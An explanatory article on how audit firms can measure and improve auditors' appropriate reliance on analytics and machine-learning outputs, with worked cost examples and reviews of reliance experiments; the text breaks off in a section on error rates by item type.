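# Getting auditors to rely appropriately on analytics and machine-learning outputs

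## What auditors rely on, and what appropriate reliance means

An external audit is an independent examination of a company's financial statements. The auditor then gives an opinion, with reasonable assurance, on whether the statements are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to change readers' decisions. Auditors cannot check every transaction by hand, so they have traditionally tested some of the company's records and drawn conclusions about the whole.

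Software now does much of this work. Some programs score every journal entry in a ledger for how unusual it is, others predict what a balance should be, and others calculate a value for an asset that has no market price. UK audit firms increasingly use automated tools to assess risk and obtain evidence, according to *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025), published by the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). Auditors still have to decide what to do with the output, and they sometimes accept incorrect results or disregard correct ones.

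### The work of an engagement team

In the engagement team that audits a client, staff and seniors do most of the testing, managers supervise and review it, and the partner signs the opinion. The team starts with risk assessment, learning how the client earns its money, how its systems process transactions and where its controls are weak. It uses this to decide which accounts are most likely to contain a material misstatement.

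How much testing the team does next depends on the risks it found. Tests of controls check whether the client's safeguards, such as a second signature on large payments, worked during the year. Auditors use substantive procedures to look for misstatements directly. In a test of details, the auditor compares recorded items with invoices, contracts or bank confirmations. In a substantive analytical procedure, the auditor forms an expectation of a balance from other data, compares it with the recorded figure and investigates any large difference.

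Seniors, managers and finally the partner then review the workpapers and check whether the evidence supports each conclusion. If the team has found a misstatement, it proposes an audit adjustment, which is a request that management correct the misstatement. Management may disagree, sometimes with good reason, and the two sides then argue over the amount. A wrong tool output that isn't caught before this stage can therefore waste the auditor's time and damage the auditor's credibility with the client.

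### Where tools enter

Auditors use automated tools as early as risk assessment. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), gives an example in *Use of Automated Tools and Techniques When Performing Risk Assessment Procedures*. An auditor downloads records from the client's databases and traces an entire population of transactions through the system to confirm how they flow.

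Auditors commonly examine journal entries because a manager can often use one to falsify the accounts. They have long filtered journals by fixed rules based on, for example, time of posting or value. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) describes an imaginary firm that adds an anomaly score to such rules. The firm considers an unsupervised machine-learning model, which uses statistical techniques to find entries unlike the rest of the ledger, and a neural network, which learns the patterns in the client's current and past data and picks out entries that deviate from them. Both find what is unusual relative to the population, so an entry that somebody consistently posts to an unusual account may look normal. The firm therefore keeps its rules running alongside the model, and it sets a combined threshold above which the team must follow up a journal.

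The FRC's example goes on to show careful use. The tool marks some journals as high risk because their values are uncommon for journals with that description at that time of posting. The team checks the values and finds them correct, which suggests that the unmarked journals with the same description may be the odd ones. The team checks those too and finds that the client recorded their descriptions wrongly, although the transactions are genuine. The auditors could reason this way only because the tool came with a feature attribution, which divides a model's score among the inputs that produced it.

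A tool that tests a whole population can produce more exceptions than a team can examine one by one. According to the IAASB's *Technology FAQ Investigating Exceptions Materiality* (2023), the auditor may then test a sample of them, provided there is a reasonable basis for conclusions about the rest. Practitioners told Li, Brazel and colleagues (*Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, 2023) that a central analytics team often runs the first test of a full population and passes the anomalies to the engagement team to investigate.

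Analytical procedures are the second place where tools matter. An audit data analytic test finds patterns or anomalies in client data by analysis, modelling or visualization, and many such tests extend the older comparison between an expected and a recorded balance. Li and colleagues built a case around such a test for an experiment with 173 senior auditors in the Netherlands. Those who worked with the test saw five charts covering five years of a division's data. Sales had grown along with the budget, the industry trend and the related accounts, but one chart showed a sharp fall in non-financial measures such as employee numbers and floor space. A division that sells more while its staff and premises shrink may be inventing some of its revenue. The auditors then formed an expectation for sales, compared it with the recorded balance and decided whether to test further.

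Revisions to the standards that the IAASB proposed in August 2026 would require the auditor's expectation of a balance to be precise enough to detect a misstatement. The auditor would also have to set a threshold for acceptable differences no higher than performance materiality, the working limit that a team sets below overall materiality. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper by the Australian standard-setter, summarizes both proposals. If a program supplies the expected balance and its error is larger than the threshold, the team will either investigate a meaningless difference or, if the error moves the expected balance toward the client's figure, see no difference.

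Complex estimates, which are reported amounts that depend on a model and uncertain assumptions, are harder still. To estimate a patent's fair value, for example, management forecasts the cash the patent will bring in and discounts it to the present. A patent that earns €10 million a year for ten years is worth about €67 million at a discount rate of 8% and about €61 million at 10%. To test management's figure, the auditor can obtain an independent value from a valuation specialist or a program. If the two values differ, the auditor may propose an audit adjustment, and many experiments use the size of that adjustment to measure how far the auditor relied on the program.

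### Appropriate reliance and the two errors

Appropriate reliance means following a tool's output when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following incorrect output, and under-reliance is departing from correct output.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The auditor follows it** | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) |
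| **The auditor departs from it** | Detrimental override (under-reliance) | Corrective override |

The IAASB's *Addressing the Risk of Overreliance on Technology* gives an example of over-reliance in which an auditor notices a discrepancy in raw material costs but chooses to rely on the system's results without investigating it. If the system is wrong, inventory and cost of sales may both be misstated in financial statements that carry a clean opinion.

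The experiment by Li and colleagues gives an example of under-reliance. All the auditors who had the charts saw the same fall in staff and floor space, but those who had inherited the data analytic test from a colleague were less likely to extend their testing than those who had helped develop it. The fall was a real warning sign of fraud, so under-reliance can also lead auditors to miss a misstatement.

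The consequences of an error in reliance depend on whether the output was an alarm or an all-clear. An auditor who follows a false alarm wastes time testing genuine journals, or starts a needless dispute with the client over a patent that management had valued sensibly. Ignoring a correct all-clear has similar effects, since the team repeats sound work or presses for an unnecessary adjustment. Accepting a wrong all-clear or dismissing a correct alarm is more dangerous because either can leave a misstatement in the accounts.

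Auditing standards require professional skepticism, which means a questioning mind and a critical assessment of audit evidence. Skeptical action is what an auditor does about a doubt, such as extending testing or raising the doubt with a supervisor. Skepticism applies to all the evidence, including what the client says, so it is not the same as distrusting the tool. In the sales case, the skeptical response was to take the chart seriously and doubt the recorded sales.

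Two further terms describe tendencies that may lead to these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a computer and not a person. For example, an auditor might give a patent value less weight when it comes from a program than when the same value comes from a human specialist. Both errors can also have other causes. An auditor may follow a wrong output because the deadline is close, or because nothing on file contradicts it. Li and colleagues attributed the weaker response among auditors who inherited the test to a lack of psychological ownership, the feeling that a test or tool is one's own. The groups did not differ in whether a computer was involved. A remedy for algorithm aversion may therefore do little for an auditor who feels that the test belongs to somebody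 else.

Whether an output is "right" is best judged for a particular audit purpose. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes an auditor who uses a tool to check whether contracts contain leases and to summarize the sections that do. The auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts, and so never looks for other obligations that may require a provision. By that standard, the auditor over-relies on the output, which is correct about leases but doesn't cover the other obligations.

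### Why "use it more" and "trust it less" are both wrong targets

A firm that has paid for a tool tends to want its auditors to use it, and a firm that has just had a bad inspection may want them to be more suspicious of it. An instruction to do either pushes all auditors in the same direction, so it helps only those who were erring in the other direction.

Suppose a tool sorts 100 journals into risky and ordinary, and gets 90 of them right. One team accepts every result, so it decides 90 journals correctly and over-relies on the tool for the other ten. A second team is wary of the tool and follows only 60 of the 90 right results and two of the ten wrong ones. It decides 68 journals correctly, under-relies on the tool for 30 and over-relies on it for two. The firm then warns both teams that the tool makes mistakes. The first team starts checking and overturns eight of the wrong results but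 also four right ones, which raises its correct decisions to 94. The second team rejects the last two wrong results but also ten more right ones, so its correct decisions fall to 60.

A campaign to increase use would have helped the second team but not the first, which was already following everything. Counts like these also leave out the size of the loss. One overlooked fraudulent journal may matter more than 30 needless checks, so a team might reasonably accept some under-reliance on the tool's all-clears. That argument does not extend to the tool's alarms, because reluctance to act on them lets fraud through.

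Trusting a tool less has another drawback, because an auditor who sets it aside must use some other method, which has errors of its own. The FRC argues that if a procedure that uses AI leaves less expected audit risk (the risk of giving a wrong opinion) than the alternatives, even after allowing for its deficient outputs, it may be appropriate to tolerate a higher chance of such outputs. The harder task is to get auditors to tell the tool's good outputs from its bad ones, so that they follow more of the good ones and fewer of the bad.

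### Responsibility under the standards

The auditor remains responsible for evidence that a tool produced. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* says that under auditing standards the human auditor is always accountable. The IAASB's August 2026 proposals, open for comment until 15 December, rest on the principle that information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. AUASB notes that the auditor would have to evaluate the information's relevance and reliability, not merely consider them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of listed companies, amended its standards on evidence and on responses to risk in June 2024. According to Deloitte's *PCAOB Clarifies Requirements Related to Use of Technology-Assisted Analysis* (2024), the amendments apply to fiscal years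 beginning after 15 December 2025. The PCAOB was concerned that technology-assisted analysis may not provide sufficient appropriate evidence if auditors design or execute it badly (Federal Register, 2024). Its amendments also cover how auditors investigate the items such analysis picks out (PCAOB, *Amendments Related to Certain Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures*). The IAASB's March 2021 guidance on overreliance warns of automation bias but, as AUASB's *IAASB Support Materials* (2021) points out, does not extend the requirements. The accountants' code of ethics also names the bias, and Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it* adds that responsibility for outputs cannot pass to a machine.

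### The kinds of intervention

These texts leave firms much of the choice of remedy. The FRC, for instance, suggests that a firm document its training and guidance on each AI tool, including strategies to mitigate automation bias, but it does not prescribe the strategies. Firms can give auditors information about a tool's accuracy, such as how often it has been right on similar items, or explain why it produced a particular result. They can involve auditors in building the tool or setting it up. They can also have auditors record their own view before they see the output, or add prompts, which are short written exercises meant to encourage a more questioning frame of mind. Finally, firms can change how auditors are held accountable by deciding who reviews the decision to follow or override a tool, what reasons the auditor must give, and whether to reward a well-founded doubt that turns out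 to have been unnecessary.

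## Measuring reliance and finding which way it is wrong

Before choosing among these interventions, a firm needs to know which error its auditors make. To find out, it has to compare their decisions with tool outputs it already knows to be right or wrong, and count the results.

### Counting the four outcomes

Suppose a tool clears 200 journals as ordinary. A reviewer later checks them all and finds that the tool was right about 170 and that the other 30 contain misstatements. The auditors had accepted the all-clear on 136 of the 170 and 21 of the 30, and tested the rest themselves. They therefore made 145 correct decisions, made up of 136 correct adherences and nine corrective overrides.

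The firm then tries two interventions, A and B, on similar sets of journals. Because a missed misstatement is worse than a needless test, the firm gives each detrimental adherence a weight of 20 and each detrimental override a weight of 1.

| | Before | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct adherence (of 170) | 136 | 153 | 145 |
| Detrimental override (of 170) | 34 | 17 | 25 |
| Detrimental adherence (of 30) | 21 | 27 | 12 |
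| Corrective override (of 30) | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 145 | 156 | 163 |
| Total cost | 454 | 557 | 265 |

Intervention A increases both accuracy and cost. The team makes 17 fewer needless tests, which saves 17, but it misses six more misstatements, which costs 120. The figure of 20 per missed misstatement is only the firm's estimate, but A would reduce total cost only if a missed misstatement cost less than about 2.8 times as much as a needless test (17 divided by 6). B reduces total cost at any ratio because it makes both errors rarer.

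Before the interventions, the auditors followed 80% of the right outputs and 70% of the wrong ones. With A they follow 90% of both, so they have become more compliant and have lost what little ability they had to tell right outputs from wrong ones. With B they follow 85% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones.

If the 200 outputs were alarms, the two costs would be reversed, because dismissing a correct alarm would be the more expensive mistake. The same counts would then give a total cost of 701 before the interventions, 367 with A and 512 with B, so the firm should choose A. The firm therefore needs separate counts for alarms and all-clears.

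A simpler measure, such as the acceptance rate that many tools log, would have misled the firm, because the auditors accepted 157 of the 200 outputs both before the interventions and with B. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows the general problem with an example in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time, people follow it 66.7% of the time, and their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. In the journals case, 157 acceptances could mean anywhere from 127 to 187 correct decisions.

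Accuracy is also a poor guide by itself. Auditors who accepted every all-clear would make 170 correct decisions, more than with B, but their cost would be 600, higher than any in the table. Yet accuracy is still the most common measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI. Sixteen reported accuracy, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. The reviewers point out that none of these measures shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

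Experimenters have found real interventions that work like intervention A. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with advice from a program that combined a car's photographs with its specifications. Some participants also saw the separate assessment from each source. The researchers made the program right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. Participants who saw the two agree followed the advice more often but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. As the researchers note, a team's accuracy can rise because people follow correct advice more often or because they get better at telling right advice from wrong, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

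Opposite effects can also cancel out, so average accuracy can hide them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters checked facts with the help of an AI assistant. Some forms of help were the most useful when the assistant was right and the most harmful when it was wrong, so overall accuracy was no higher than that of raters working without them.

When the only choice is whether to test a journal, rejecting a wrong output produces the right decision. But an auditor who rejects a wrong valuation still has to find a better one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted an AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. A firm that tests valuations should therefore record both whether the auditor departed from the tool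 and how close the final figure was to a defensible one.

### Recording the auditor's first view

An auditor who accepts a correct all-clear may have intended to clear the journal anyway. To tell whether the output influenced the decision, the firm has to ask for the auditor's own view before showing the output. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), researchers can also use a person's initial prediction to compare the final decisions with the best ones possible from combining the information in that prediction and the AI's.

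Suppose the auditors in the journals case had recorded a first view of each journal, and nobody changed a view that the tool confirmed. They might have reached their 145 correct decisions as follows.

| Auditor's first view | Tool's output | Journals | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 26 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 |

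The middle rows give two measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, according to Raees and Papangelis. Relative AI reliance is how often an auditor who was wrong at first switches to the tool's answer when the tool is right, here 26 of 60 cases, or 43%. Relative self-reliance is how often an auditor who was right at first keeps their answer when the tool is wrong, here 9 of 15 cases, or 60%. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review used the first measure and nine used the second.

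The rows also show less over-reliance than the team's 70% rate of following wrong all-clears suggests. Of the 21 journals where the team followed a wrong all-clear, the auditors had already made the same mistake unaided on 15, and they switched from a right answer on only six. The 15 shared mistakes account for 300 of the total cost of 454. Changing how auditors react when the tool disagrees with them will not prevent these mistakes. To catch them, the team needs another source of evidence, such as the fixed rules that the FRC's imaginary firm ran alongside its model. The auditors also rejected correct advice in 34 of the 60 cases where they had been wrong unaided.

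Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare for the same reason. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's. By that definition, the journals team's over-reliance rate is 40% (6 of 15), compared with 70% if every wrong output counts, and its under-reliance rate is 57%, compared with 20%. Both definitions are valid, but a firm can compare its own rate with a published one only if both use the same denominator.

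Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure with two or more steps, in which people decide, see the advice and may then revise their decision. This takes more time than an auditor normally spends, and writing down a first view can change the final one. Reliance rates measured this way may therefore differ from those on engagements where nobody asks for a first view.

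### Weight of advice

Auditors who receive a valuation often move part of the way toward it. Researchers measure the size of that move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

For example, an auditor first values a patent at €66 million, sees a program's estimate of €60 million, and settles on €64 million. The weight of advice is (64 − 66) / (60 − 66), or 0.33. An auditor who ignores the program has a weight of 0, and one who adopts its estimate has a weight of 1.

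The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, and it gives erratic results when the two are close. An auditor who starts at €60.5 million, sees advice of €60 million and ends at €59 million has a weight of 3, although the change was small. The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice. Analysts have to decide in advance how to treat such cases, since a few can shift the average.

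Whether a weight of 0.33 is too low or too high also depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If their errors are independent and neither runs consistently high or low, the best weight on the program is the auditor's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Suppose the auditor's estimates typically miss by €6 million and the program's by €3 million. The best weight is then 36 / (36 + 9), or 0.8, so the auditor who chose 0.33 relied too little on the program. If the typical errors were reversed, the best weight would be 0.2 and the same auditor would have relied slightly too much.

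People do not always err in the same direction. *Algorithm appreciation* describes six experiments that used the weight of advice to measure reliance. In them, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They estimated quantities from a picture and forecast the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. Other researchers had predicted the opposite result. None of these tasks is much like an audit, where the advice competes with figures the client wants to keep.

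### Senior auditors and a bank's loan losses

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, found that auditors in that position did discount a computer's advice. The auditors proposed smaller adjustments to management's complex estimates when contradictory evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The difference was especially large when management had used relatively objective inputs. The details and figures below come from an earlier working paper on the experiment, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, and the published figures may differ.

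The participants were 170 seniors from the Big 4 audit networks, with about four years' experience on average. Each played the in-charge auditor of a fictional bank and examined its allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it does not expect to recover in full. The allowance depended partly on the value of the property securing the loans. Many appraisals were out of date, and both the bank and the audit firm had raised them to reflect rising prices. The bank had raised them more aggressively, so the audit firm calculated that the bank's earnings were $28 million too high. Management was confident in its method and preferred not to adjust. The seniors then stated how large an adjustment they would propose.

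The researchers varied the source of the audit firm's evidence and how the bank had updated its property values. Half of the cases attributed the evidence to the firm's in-house valuation specialists and half to a proprietary AI system called Amadeus, but the evidence was identical. In one version of the bank's process, it applied monthly data from two published price indices uniformly. In the other, its loan officers and credit analysts relied on their own judgment, using brokers' opinions, comparable sales and local trends. The working paper calls the first version more "structured" and the second less so, while the published article describes their inputs as objective and subjective. Each senior saw one of the four combinations.

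| Average proposed adjustment ($ million) | Human specialists | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's inputs relatively subjective | 22.13 | 19.94 |
| Bank's inputs relatively objective | 19.81 | 11.20 |

When the bank had used price indices, seniors with evidence from the AI system proposed 43% less than those with the same evidence from human specialists. When the bank had relied on its staff's judgment, the gap was only $2.19 million, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16, the probability of a gap at least that large if the source had no effect).

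The researchers' explanation starts from the idea that people weigh competing evidence relatively, so giving one side more weight means giving the other less. Auditors like evidence they can verify, so they find a bank's index data more persuasive than its loan officers' opinions. The seniors rated the quality of management's evidence higher when it was index data, whoever had supplied the firm's own evidence. But only those with evidence from the AI system proposed reliably smaller adjustments as a result. Aversion to the algorithm thus seems to have affected how the seniors used management's evidence, not how good they thought it was. Co-author Jenny Ulla said in an article from the University of Illinois's business school, *In AI, we (sort of) trust* (Gies Business, 2022), that auditors don't discount the AI if the client's estimate rests on subjective information but tend to if it rests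 on more objective information.

The index data warranted less reliance than it received. The audit firm had examined three indices, and the bank had used only the two that gave the highest values. The calculation was uniform and easy to check, but management had chosen the inputs.

Other causes may have contributed. Seniors with evidence from the AI system worried more about its expertise and thought it would be harder to persuade management to adjust based on that evidence. The researchers reached the same conclusions after controlling for each concern in turn, but the seniors rated these concerns after making their decisions, so the controls only reduce the doubt. The second concern matters in practice because an auditor who accepts the program's value but dreads arguing with the client needs support in that argument more than reassurance about the program.

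The statistical support for the combined effect is moderate. The researchers report p = 0.02 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. They also excluded 29 of the 199 seniors for misidentifying the source of the firm's evidence or the bank's method. With all 199 included, the p-value rises to 0.16. Twelve of the excluded seniors came from the group with the AI system and objective inputs, and three came from the group with human specialists and subjective inputs. The researchers argue, reasonably, that inattentive participants add noise, but removing people because of how they responded to the materials can also leave groups that are no longer comparable.

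### When the tool is always right

The seniors read that their firm considered the source's predictions reasonably accurate and accepted them as audit evidence, and the case included hints that management's figure was biased. Giving the firm's evidence considerable weight was therefore sensible in all four groups. A senior who would accept any number from Amadeus would have proposed the full $28 million and looked like the most careful auditor in the experiment. The experiment could reveal only under-reliance, because no senior saw a wrong output.

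The experiment had to keep the quality of the evidence constant to isolate the effect of the source. The same design can mislead a firm that uses it to compare remedies. If the firm in the journals case had tested its interventions only on the 170 correct all-clears, A would have beaten B by 153 to 145, and the firm would have adopted the intervention that increased its costs. A test on only the 30 wrong all-clears would favor B, but a team that ignored the tool would do better still. The same caution applies to later experiments that measure reliance by proposed adjustments when the tool's evidence is always sound.

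The loan-loss case also has no known correct answer. The researchers measured aversion as the difference between seniors' responses to human specialists and to an AI system, but seniors fell well short of the full $28 million with both. In the groups with objective inputs, the shortfall was $8.19 million with specialists and $16.80 million with the AI system. If $28 million was the right figure, eliminating algorithm aversion would have closed only about half of the larger shortfall. The rest may reflect a general reluctance to press clients, or a fair view that the truth lay between the two estimates.

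The seniors also did not record a first estimate, so nobody can calculate a true weight of advice for them. Treating management's figure as the starting point gives rough weights of 0.40 for the AI system and 0.71 for the specialists when inputs were objective, but that figure is not the auditor's own view. Each senior made one decision, and only 4% had used AI on an engagement. According to the working paper, reliance might rise or fall with familiarity, since experienced users will also have seen the system make mistakes. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence specificity and auditors heuristic responses to human and non human specialists*, continue the comparison between AI and human specialists.

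### Diagnosing a team's own error

A firm cannot assume that its auditors share those seniors' aversion. Gies Business' *Study* (2025), which summarizes later research, reports that auditors rely more on algorithms that learn than on static ones when a task is hard to predict, and that how a firm describes the AI's adaptability affects their reliance. A diagnosis should therefore cover one tool, one task and one type of output at a time, and the tool should be described to the auditors as the firm normally describes it.

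The practice material needs both right and wrong outputs. Closed engagements can supply some of it, but teams usually follow up only the items they doubted, so items the tool wrongly cleared and everyone accepted stay hidden. The firm has to re-test a sample of the accepted items to find them. It can also add seeded errors, which are known mistakes, to see whether reviewers catch them.

Wrong outputs may be too rare in real work to measure how auditors respond to them. The firm can then run an exercise with a higher share of wrong outputs and correct for the mixture afterward. Suppose auditors in the exercise follow 80% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones, and the tool is right 95% of the time in normal use. In 1,000 real all-clears, the firm should then expect 190 detrimental overrides and 35 detrimental adherences, for a total cost of 890 at the earlier prices. The correction assumes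 that auditors would behave the same way with a more reliable tool, but they may not, since people who keep finding mistakes in an exercise are likely to become warier. *Adjust for Trust* used sequences of 30 problems with an AI that was right 71% or 64% of the time, so each participant saw roughly nine to eleven wrong recommendations.

Somebody should also write down what counts as a wrong output before the exercise begins. *Human-AI Complementarity* classified each case by whether the assistant's final judgment was correct, but noted that the evidence shown with a wrong judgment might still have been useful and even valid. An audit tool can also flag the right journal for a poor reason, and the firm should judge such a case by the audit purpose, as with the FRC's lease summaries.

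The auditors then work through the material. Only half of them record a first view of each item, so that the firm can see whether doing so changes their decisions. The results will resemble one of these patterns.

| Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Most | Most | The auditors accept almost everything, and over-reliance is the main error |
| Few | Few | The auditors discount the tool in general, and under-reliance is the main error |
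| Few | Most | The auditors override the wrong items, perhaps because correct outputs look odd and mistaken ones look plausible |
| Most | Few | Reliance is largely appropriate |

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise recommends evaluating people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately. The rates are imprecise when there are few wrong outputs. If auditors follow 21 of 30 wrong outputs, the observed rate is 70%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%. The range is wider if the same few people made all the decisions.

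Once the firm knows whether auditors rely too much or too little, it still has to find out why. To test for algorithm aversion, it can do as Commerford and colleagues did and attribute the same value to a specialist in one version of a fictional case and to a program in another. If auditors respond alike to both, aversion is probably not the problem. Li and colleagues' finding suggests also comparing auditors who helped develop a test with those who inherited it. Auditors' first views help too, because they show whether an auditor gave up the right view or never saw the warning sign.

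Questionnaires are a weaker substitute. Raees and Papangelis observe that people may trust a system greatly just because it agrees with them, and that others may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. An auditor who rates their trust in the tool as low may accept its results every evening in the last week of an audit. Asking auditors for their reasons is still useful after the counts are collected, because they can say whether time, the client or the tool led them to a decision.

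The firm should work out the rates for each auditor as well as for the team. A team that follows half of the correct outputs and half of the wrong ones may be made up of people who are unsure about every item, or of some who accept everything and others who accept nothing. In the second case, the two groups need different remedies.

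## Telling auditors how accurate a tool is

Auditors may rely on a tool too much or too little because they misjudge how accurate it is. The obvious remedy is to tell them how often the tool is right. A firm can publish a single accuracy rate, give separate error rates for different types of item, or attach a confidence score to each output. It can also describe how the tool works, for example by saying that it learns from new data. Such a description can change how much auditors rely on the tool, even though it doesn't measure accuracy.

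### An overall accuracy rate

A tool's overall accuracy rate helps an auditor decide whether to follow it or work alone. If the tool classifies 95% of journals correctly and the auditor working alone classifies 88% correctly, following the tool will usually give the better result. The auditor needs both numbers, but may have only a vague idea of their own accuracy.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested disclosure outside auditing, with 545 people recruited online in the United States. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. For each of five transcripts, they guessed which contestant was truthful, then saw an AI's guess and could keep their own or switch. The researchers selected the transcripts so that the AI was right on one,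 two or three of the five, and told about half the participants how accurate it was. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, without the rate | Switched, with the rate | Final accuracy, without the rate | Final accuracy, with the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

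People who weren't told the AI's accuracy rate relied on the worst AI about as much as on the best. On average they expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, so disclosing the rate made a difference only when the AI was less accurate than that. Among participants with the worst AI, those who weren't told the rate gave final answers about five percentage points less accurate than their first guesses, while those who were told lost no accuracy. The researchers count this as a benefit of disclosure, but the two groups' final answers were almost equally accurate, because the informed group had started with less accurate guesses. The evidence is stronger for the AI that was right 40% of the time, where informed participants gave more accurate final answers.

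Disclosure did not correct under-reliance on the best AI. A participant who copied all its guesses would have scored 60%, yet both groups scored below 50%. Participants' confidence in their own guesses averaged about 60%, although only 37% of those guesses were right, so an AI with 60% accuracy would look no better to them than their own judgment. A firm that publishes a tool's accuracy should therefore also tell auditors how accurate their own unaided work is, which it can calculate from the initial judgments it recorded during the diagnosis.

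Unlike the game-show participants, auditors expect a reviewer to question their decisions, and that may change how they interpret an accuracy rate. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, a working paper by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), examined this with 410 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants imagined that they owned a house and estimated its value from photographs, a description and the prices of comparable properties. Some needed the value to decide whether to sell, which the researchers call an operating decision. Others needed it for a small-business loan application, a reporting decision that a loan officer would review.

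Each participant then received a second estimate, either from a real-estate agent called Val Jones or from an online algorithm called eValEstate. Half of them also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate, meaning within $5,000 of the sale price. The 2×2×2 design varied the adviser, the type of decision and whether participants saw the accuracy rate. The advice was always 6% below the participant's own estimate, and the researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice.

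| Average weight of advice | Without the rate | With the 90% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, deciding whether to sell | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Agent, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The rate increased reliance on the algorithm when people were deciding whether to sell, but not when they were filling in a loan application. It increased reliance on the agent in both settings, though the evidence for the selling decision was weak (p = 0.09, one-sided). The test of whether the effect depends on adviser and setting together gave a p-value of 0.02 one-sided, or about 0.05 two-sided.

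According to the researchers, people who must justify a decision examine the information more critically, and a rate of 90% then reminds them that the algorithm makes mistakes. People tend to forgive such mistakes less readily in algorithms than in humans. The paper cites an experiment in which auditors who had heard second-hand about a specialist's errors discounted evidence from an AI system more heavily than evidence from a human. The participants' ratings fit this account, because the rate made the agent, but not the algorithm, seem more credible to loan applicants.

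Another possibility is that the accuracy rate had little to add. Even without seeing it, people relied on the algorithm much more for the loan application than for the selling decision. In a follow-up with 101 participants, 54% chose the algorithm over the agent when their goal was an objective estimate, compared with 37% when the goal was an accurate one (p = 0.07). They also rated humans as more prone to bias and algorithms as more prone to error. Someone who chooses an algorithm because it looks impartial may not care much about its accuracy rate. The researchers acknowledge that reliance may already have been as high as it could go, but they prefer their own explanation. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

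The study also cannot show whether anybody relied on the advice appropriately. Taken literally, the 90% rate called for very heavy reliance. A participant who valued the house at $300,000 would have received advice of $282,000. If the price had a 90% chance of falling within $5,000 of the advice, it had the same chance of being at least $13,000 below the participant's own estimate. But the researchers calculated the advice from that estimate, so the rate did not describe a real record of predictions.

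In a pilot, the researchers also compared accuracy rates of 90% and 99% and found no significant difference in reliance (p = 0.85), even though a 99% accurate adviser would be wrong a tenth as often. The evidence from a pilot is weak, but people may treat any high rate as a general sign of quality and ignore the exact number.

An auditor's position is closer to the loan applicant's than to the seller's, so a firm should not assume that publishing a good accuracy rate will fix under-reliance. The comparison is loose, though, because the participants were not auditors, and the advice always lowered the value of something they were supposed to own, whereas an auditor has no such stake in a client's patent.

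### Error rates by type of item

Auditors cannot learn from an overall accuracy rate which outputs to doubt, even if they take the rate at face value. A rate of 95% means that one output in 20 is wrong, but an auditor who knows only the rate has to treat every output as equally likely to be wrong. Suppose a tool clears 1,000 journals as ordinary, of which 900 are routine entries and 100 are unusual, such as manual entries for one-off transactions. As before, the calculation below gives a missed misstatement a weight of 20 and a needless test a weight of 1. It also assumes that testing a journal always reveals any misstatement in it.

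| | Routine | Unusual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals cleared | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| All-clears that are right | 890 | 60 | 950 |
| All-clears that are wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 60% | 95% |
| Cost of accepting them all | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Cost of testing them all | 890 | 60 | 950 |

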